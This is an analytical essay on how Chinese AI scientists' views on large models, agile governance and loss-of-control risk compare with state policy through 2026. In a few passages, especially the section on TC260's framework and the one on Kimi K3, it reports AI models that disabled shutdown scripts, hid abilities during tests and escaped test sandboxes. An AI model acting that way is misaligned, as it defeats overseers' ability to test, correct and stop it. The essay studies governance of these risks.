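Zhu's technical objection is that large models capture statistical patterns in language but have no real understanding of causes. Hannas and colleagues quote an earlier version of this objection, in which he also said that large models cannot be interpreted, may leak data, have no cognitive architecture and lack mathematical reasoning. He compared China's achievements with large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon, since the climber gets closer but can never reach it that way.

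Zhu told Tencent Technology that buying chips and building data centres wastes resources if nobody has a good use for them, and that investors have paid too early for what an immature technology might one day be worth. He conceded that a bubble can leave useful infrastructure behind. He also accused Chinese companies of imitation. In 2023 many of them rushed out similar products in what the press called the "battle of a hundred models". Zhu told Yuan that this had wasted resources without producing breakthroughs.

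Zhu blames the imitation on a story he says Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington tell together. According to the story, AGI will come from ever larger models, so whoever has the most chips will win. Capital and talent then flow to the United States, and the data centres will stay there even if the bubble bursts. He complains that Chinese conferences amplify the story by inviting American experts to repeat it.

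The story may well serve American interests, but it could still be true. Zhu said in the speech that the fall in technology shares had confirmed the doubts he raised in January 2025, including doubts about the large-model route itself. Falling shares are some evidence that investors paid too much, but they cannot show whether the route works. Railway investors lost fortunes in the nineteenth century even though the railways worked.

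The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek is similarly limited as evidence. DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million training a model that seemed to match much more expensive rivals, and BIGAI presents this as good news for Zhu. It weakens the claim that only those with the most chips can compete. But DeepSeek's product is itself a large language model, so it also shows how much developers could still get out of the method Zhu rejects.

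Zhu has a stake in the argument too, because BIGAI does research that needs five or ten years. He complained to Tencent Technology that such research struggles to find support while investors chase trends. This doesn't make him wrong, but his motives deserve the same scrutiny he gives to other people's.

### Zhu's attack on extinction warnings

In the speech, Zhu said companies had turned three misjudgements into marketing: the belief that large models are AGI, the belief that scale will produce AGI, and talk of human extinction. He said start-ups make their technology sound dangerous to seem powerful and attract capital. His example was Anthropic, which he said had withheld its Mythos 5 model from the public as too risky and then used the impression of scarcity to promote its shares. He added that safety and regulation still matter.

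Zhu criticised scientists' appeals for a pause without naming Zeng, who signed one. The criticism has some force against company leaders who warn of catastrophe while raising money to build the technology, but much less against Zeng, who runs a safety institute and has no frontier model to sell. More importantly, questioning a speaker's motives doesn't refute the argument. To answer Zeng, Zhu would have to show that superintelligence is impossible, or that somebody knows how to make it safe. The first would be hard for him to argue, since he expects AGI himself.

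### The evidence by late 2026

Zhu regards large models as a dead end. Many other Chinese scientists also have doubts about them, but most make a more modest claim. Hannas and colleagues cite Tang Jie, founder of the large-model company Zhipu, who thinks that making models bigger still has a long way to go but does not guarantee AGI. Tang would add to large models, as would Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who wants to combine them with brain-inspired systems and robots.

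Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese research papers on the limits of large models and highlighted 24 of the 63 they reviewed. Because they were looking for such papers, the count is evidence that some Chinese researchers doubt large models, but not of how common those doubts are. A later study, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), found that large models still accounted for a significant part of China's AI investment while leading state-funded institutes explored alternatives.

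Large models' results in mathematics are strong evidence against Zhu's technical objection. As early as July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a gold-medal score. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. They could not have copied the answers, because the organisers set new problems every year. Zhu's claim that large models lack mathematical reasoning is therefore no longer tenable. He could still call what they do pattern matching, but he would have to accept that pattern matching can do far more than he said.

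The Olympiad results do not show that scale alone is enough, because developers have also changed how models train, given them time to reason and connected them to tools. Zhu may be right if he means only that adding data, parameters and chips will not produce AGI, but few leading companies now rely on those alone. His criticism of the race depends on the stronger claim that systems built around large models will stop improving, which has not happened in mathematics.

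Zhou's figures from July 2026 seem to support Zhu more. Zhou told the WAIC science forum that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5% to 88% in a year, while its completion rate for whole research tasks had stayed close to 3% for 18 months. 龙 and 王 also reported that Sun Baode, a materials scientist, thinks AI does not design experiments or gather data on its own initiative. Zhu would expect both results, since he says large models cannot set their own tasks.

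Zhou instead attributed the gap to models getting far less feedback to learn from in science. A computer can check a program within seconds, while an experiment may take months and usually fails. The Olympiad results fit his explanation, because a grader can check a proof far faster than a laboratory can finish an experiment. If Zhou is right, large models should improve at science once automated laboratories and good simulations give them faster feedback, whereas if Zhu is right, they should stay near 3% until someone gives them a different architecture.

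Zhu accepts that large models help with conversation, writing and programming, but says that this neither makes them AGI nor shows that they are on the way to it. The distinction mattered when OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026. Social media filled with claims that AGI had arrived, while others called the claims hasty, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 发布后，OpenAI 又自曝「外星思维」，AGI 真的来了？* (2026). A system can do its assigned tasks very well and still be unable to run a household or understand what a colleague has left unsaid. Zhu told WAIC that large models show no social intelligence of this kind. That goes too far, since Hannas and colleagues note that successive GPT models had improved on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states.

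The reply is logically sound, but it makes Zhu's claim harder to test. Under his definition, a system that cured diseases and proved theorems on request would still not be AGI if it never chose its own goals. He can keep that definition whatever large models achieve, but then it is little help in judging whether the race is a waste of money. It is even less help in judging danger, because a system that only follows instructions can do great harm if someone tells it to.

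## Xue Lan on regulation, and how far the state shares these views

Zhou, Zeng and Zhu disagree about where AI is heading. Xue asks what a regulator should do while nobody can settle that disagreement. He starts from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. In *Agile Governance*, a podcast from a 2026 World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, he told Kuo that AI makes this old problem worse because the time between new frontier models has shrunk from about half a year to as little as a few weeks, and because AI reaches almost every part of life, whereas biotechnology affects only some industries. By the time a regulator has reviewed all the evidence, consulted every expert and closed every gap in a rule, the technology will already have changed.

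Xue explained his alternative, agile governance, to Senator Sanders in April 2026, in answers that appear in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He said regulators should act quickly, accept that their rules will have gaps, and fix those gaps later. He also said they should work with companies instead of treating them as adversaries, and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge would do, unless there is a clear danger to the public.

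Xue sees rules more as a way to help a technology spread than as a restraint on it. In the speech he published in July 2026, he pointed out that cars were toys for the rich until governments built roads and introduced driving licences and traffic lights. He thinks AI needs equivalents, such as audits, liability rules and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision.

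### Agile governance in practice

Xue's example for Sanders was China's interim rule on generative AI services. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft rule in April 2023, took comments for a month, and issued the final version with six other agencies in July.

The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, and retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. In the final version, the agencies asked only for effective measures to improve the data. They also dropped the three-month deadline and the draft's own scale of fines, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public.

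The speed and the concessions both fit Xue's description, but the concessions have another explanation. A study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, links the softer text to the Party's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). A government that wanted growth would have made similar concessions without any theory of regulation.

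The rule is also stricter in some places. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. Singer and colleagues found that these assessments mainly serve to prevent politically sensitive content. Xue's exception for clear dangers to the public therefore matters a great deal, because the state decides what counts as one. Chinese regulators have not always preferred nudges, either. In April 2021 they fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power.

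A deeper difficulty is that agile governance suits mistakes that a regulator can correct. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the regulator can change the rules, though some people may suffer first. A system that escapes human control may leave nobody able to revise them. Xue allows heavier measures against a clear danger, but the danger of losing control might become clear only when it is too late.

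### The *People's Daily* interview

Xue takes that danger seriously. At the end of July 2026 *People's Daily* published an interview with him, which Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy, translated. He divided the risks of AI into three kinds:

- misuse, including deliberate harm
- loss of control, which he called "the most concerning one"
- systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society

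He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear, but that systemic risk was only starting because few societies yet used AI on a very large scale.

Xue also said that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer directly. He described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, so nobody could know how capable it might become, and said that people must avoid reaching that stage. He did not say who should stop a company from reaching it, or at what point. Agile governance doesn't settle these questions, because it relies on correcting rules after seeing what happens.

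The interview contains much praise for Xi's foresight and the Party's ability to learn, which is normal in a Party newspaper. Xue's ranking of the risks is more informative. His three kinds resemble those in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Chinese regulators use a different scheme, so on this point, at least, Xue was not repeating an official text.

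### Three ways to reach the same view

When a researcher and an official say the same thing, the state may have taken up the researcher's view, or the researcher may be repeating the state's. They may also have reached it separately, perhaps by reading the same foreign research. Several kinds of evidence help to tell these apart:

- **Order in time.** Whoever spoke first cannot have copied the other, though both may have copied somebody else.
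- **Shared wording.** An unusual phrase is better evidence of influence than a common idea.
- **Appointments.** A post gives a researcher access, but ministries may also choose people who already agree with them.
- **Money.** Staff and budgets show how much a government wants something done.
- **Binding rules.** These show what it will impose on companies even at some cost to growth.

The national committee that Xue chairs made "agile governance" one of eight principles for AI in 2019, and later state documents used the same phrase. The central Party and government offices included it in guidelines on the ethics of science in 2022, and the cyberspace regulator included it in its first AI safety framework in 2024. The World Economic Forum had already used the term in a 2018 white paper, but Xue's committee probably helped to bring it into Chinese policy. The committee is itself an official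 body, so this was partly a case of one state body borrowing from another.

### Human control in the official texts

The regulator's frameworks also show the state's growing attention to loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces this change. In the September 2024 framework, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. In September 2025, they added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

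Scientists raised these dangers first. The Beijing red lines of March 2024 included self-copying and the pursuit of power, six months before the first framework. In May 2024 Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". This timing is consistent with the state learning from its experts, but the drafters could equally have read the same foreign research as the experts.

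Experts and technical committees had already supplied much of the vocabulary Xi used in his speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Singer and colleagues note that Xue's committee had used almost the same phrase about human control in its 2021 code of ethics. The Party's Politburo had listed the monitoring, warning and response systems after a study session in April 2025. Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", categories from the regulator's frameworks.

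Xi also called for fast growth in the same speech. He described AI as a new engine of the world economy and urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity". He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability, but did not say which should take priority if the two conflict.

The next framework came two months later. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, had drafted it under the regulator's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats Xi's sentence about human control almost word for word, so by then the committee was taking this language from Xi.

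TC260 calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority" and the prevention of risk the starting point and the goal of its work. It is more concrete about danger than Xi was, citing reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may fail to foresee or control the speed and direction of the change. This resembles Xue's warning from six weeks earlier, but the interval is too short to show that he influenced it. TC260's warning is weaker, since it asks for vigilance where Xue wanted people to avoid the stage of self-improvement altogether.

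TC260 uses *anquan* in its broad sense, so its list of safety risks also includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

None of this directly binds developers. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the new framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 are more specific. According to the Reuters report, they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and leave the final decision to the user. These requirements are useful if an agent tries to delete somebody's files, but they don't limit how capable an agent may become. China has added AI to its Cybersecurity Law, and a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that the government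 was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

### How experts built a Chinese safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted in Paris in February 2025, is the best-documented case of experts influencing the state. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes for AI safety at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and several well-connected Chinese researchers wanted China to have a counterpart.

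Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference in June 2024 welcomed the idea. In July the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese research network, five months before the association appeared.

The government avoided choosing among existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association links them and gives Xue, Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao a platform abroad. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, said the association had government support, but it was unclear which department provided that support.

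The case is much weaker on money and powers. In June 2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The British and American institutes tested models, while the Chinese association mainly represented the country in international talks, although some of its members ran tests of their own. The experts had won an institution that could not restrain a Chinese company. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to take part in the international talks.

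### Rejecting a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's researchers warned that AI could escape human control, and its chief executive called for slower development. *Global Times*, a nationalist Party newspaper, attacked the calls as a "Cold War" tactic, according to *The Straits Times*. Yet *People's Daily* had printed Xue's remark about a pause only weeks earlier. Chinese state media evidently let a Chinese scholar raise the question of a pause, even though they object when an American company proposes a slowdown.

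Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September with a different emphasis from Xue's. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure. A Straits Times columnist concluded in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

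Chen's worry about American models is reasonable, but Chinese models can cause the same trouble. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

A government can fear losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down, particularly if it suspects that slowing down would preserve an American lead. The attacks on Anthropic are therefore weak evidence that Beijing dismisses the danger, but much stronger evidence that it rejects the kind of pause Zeng supported in 2023.

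### What Chinese developers publish

Company practice is a harder test than speeches. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters, gives the results:

| Safety information | Models | Share |
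|---|---|---|
| Test results for that model at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Test results for that model at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

These figures measure only what companies published. Companies may also have tested privately, and the 2023 rule requires them to submit some assessments to the regulator but not to publish them. The figures also count a minor variant the same as a flagship model and include no American companies for comparison. Even so, outsiders usually cannot check whether a new Chinese model is safe, and the state has not forced developers to make this possible.

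Officials have preferred voluntary measures. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), a research academy under the same ministry invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, with certificates and public results to follow. This is agile governance as Xue describes it, with officials nudging companies instead of penalizing them. SemiAnalysis's count, which runs to September, suggests that publication had not yet become normal.

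### Each view beside state policy

The state's 2023 rule gave development and security equal weight a year before Zhou drew his 45° line. Zhou's law looks like an attempt to make that official principle measurable, and his later praise for the leadership's consistency suggests that he sees it as compatible with the state's position.

The state has not adopted the measurement. TC260 grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Capability therefore affects the grade, but safety does not have to rise at the same rate as capability. Wen even rejected the search for a fixed balance point and said safeguards should match the particular risk.

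Officials share part of Zhu's complaint about waste. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to build industries in AI, computing power and electric cars. A month later an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI. Zhu had complained earlier, but the government had its own reasons for concern, because it was fighting price wars and overcapacity in several industries when these officials spoke.

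A state-run site could carry Zhu's January 2025 interview with little risk to the government because he did not criticize the ministries. The government continued to support large models despite his criticism. In his WAIC speech, Xi praised the "AI Plus" initiative, which relies heavily on large models to spread AI through the economy.

| View | Where the state agrees | Where it does not | Likeliest explanation |
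|---|---|---|---|
| Xue: agile governance | The term is a principle in the safety frameworks | Control of political content is strict from the start | The state took up the idea, partly through Xue's committee |
| Zhou: safety and capability rise at the same rate | Development and security carry equal weight | No required rate, and innovation is the "first priority" | Zhou gave the state's formula a technical form |
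| Zeng: risk of human extinction | The frameworks cover loss of control and threats to human survival | No pause, and no duty to prove safety before building | Experts influenced the account of the danger but not the remedy |
| Zhu: the large-model race is a mistake | Officials warn against copycat projects, and the state funds other approaches | Large models remain central to industrial policy | Zhu and officials reached the complaint about waste separately |
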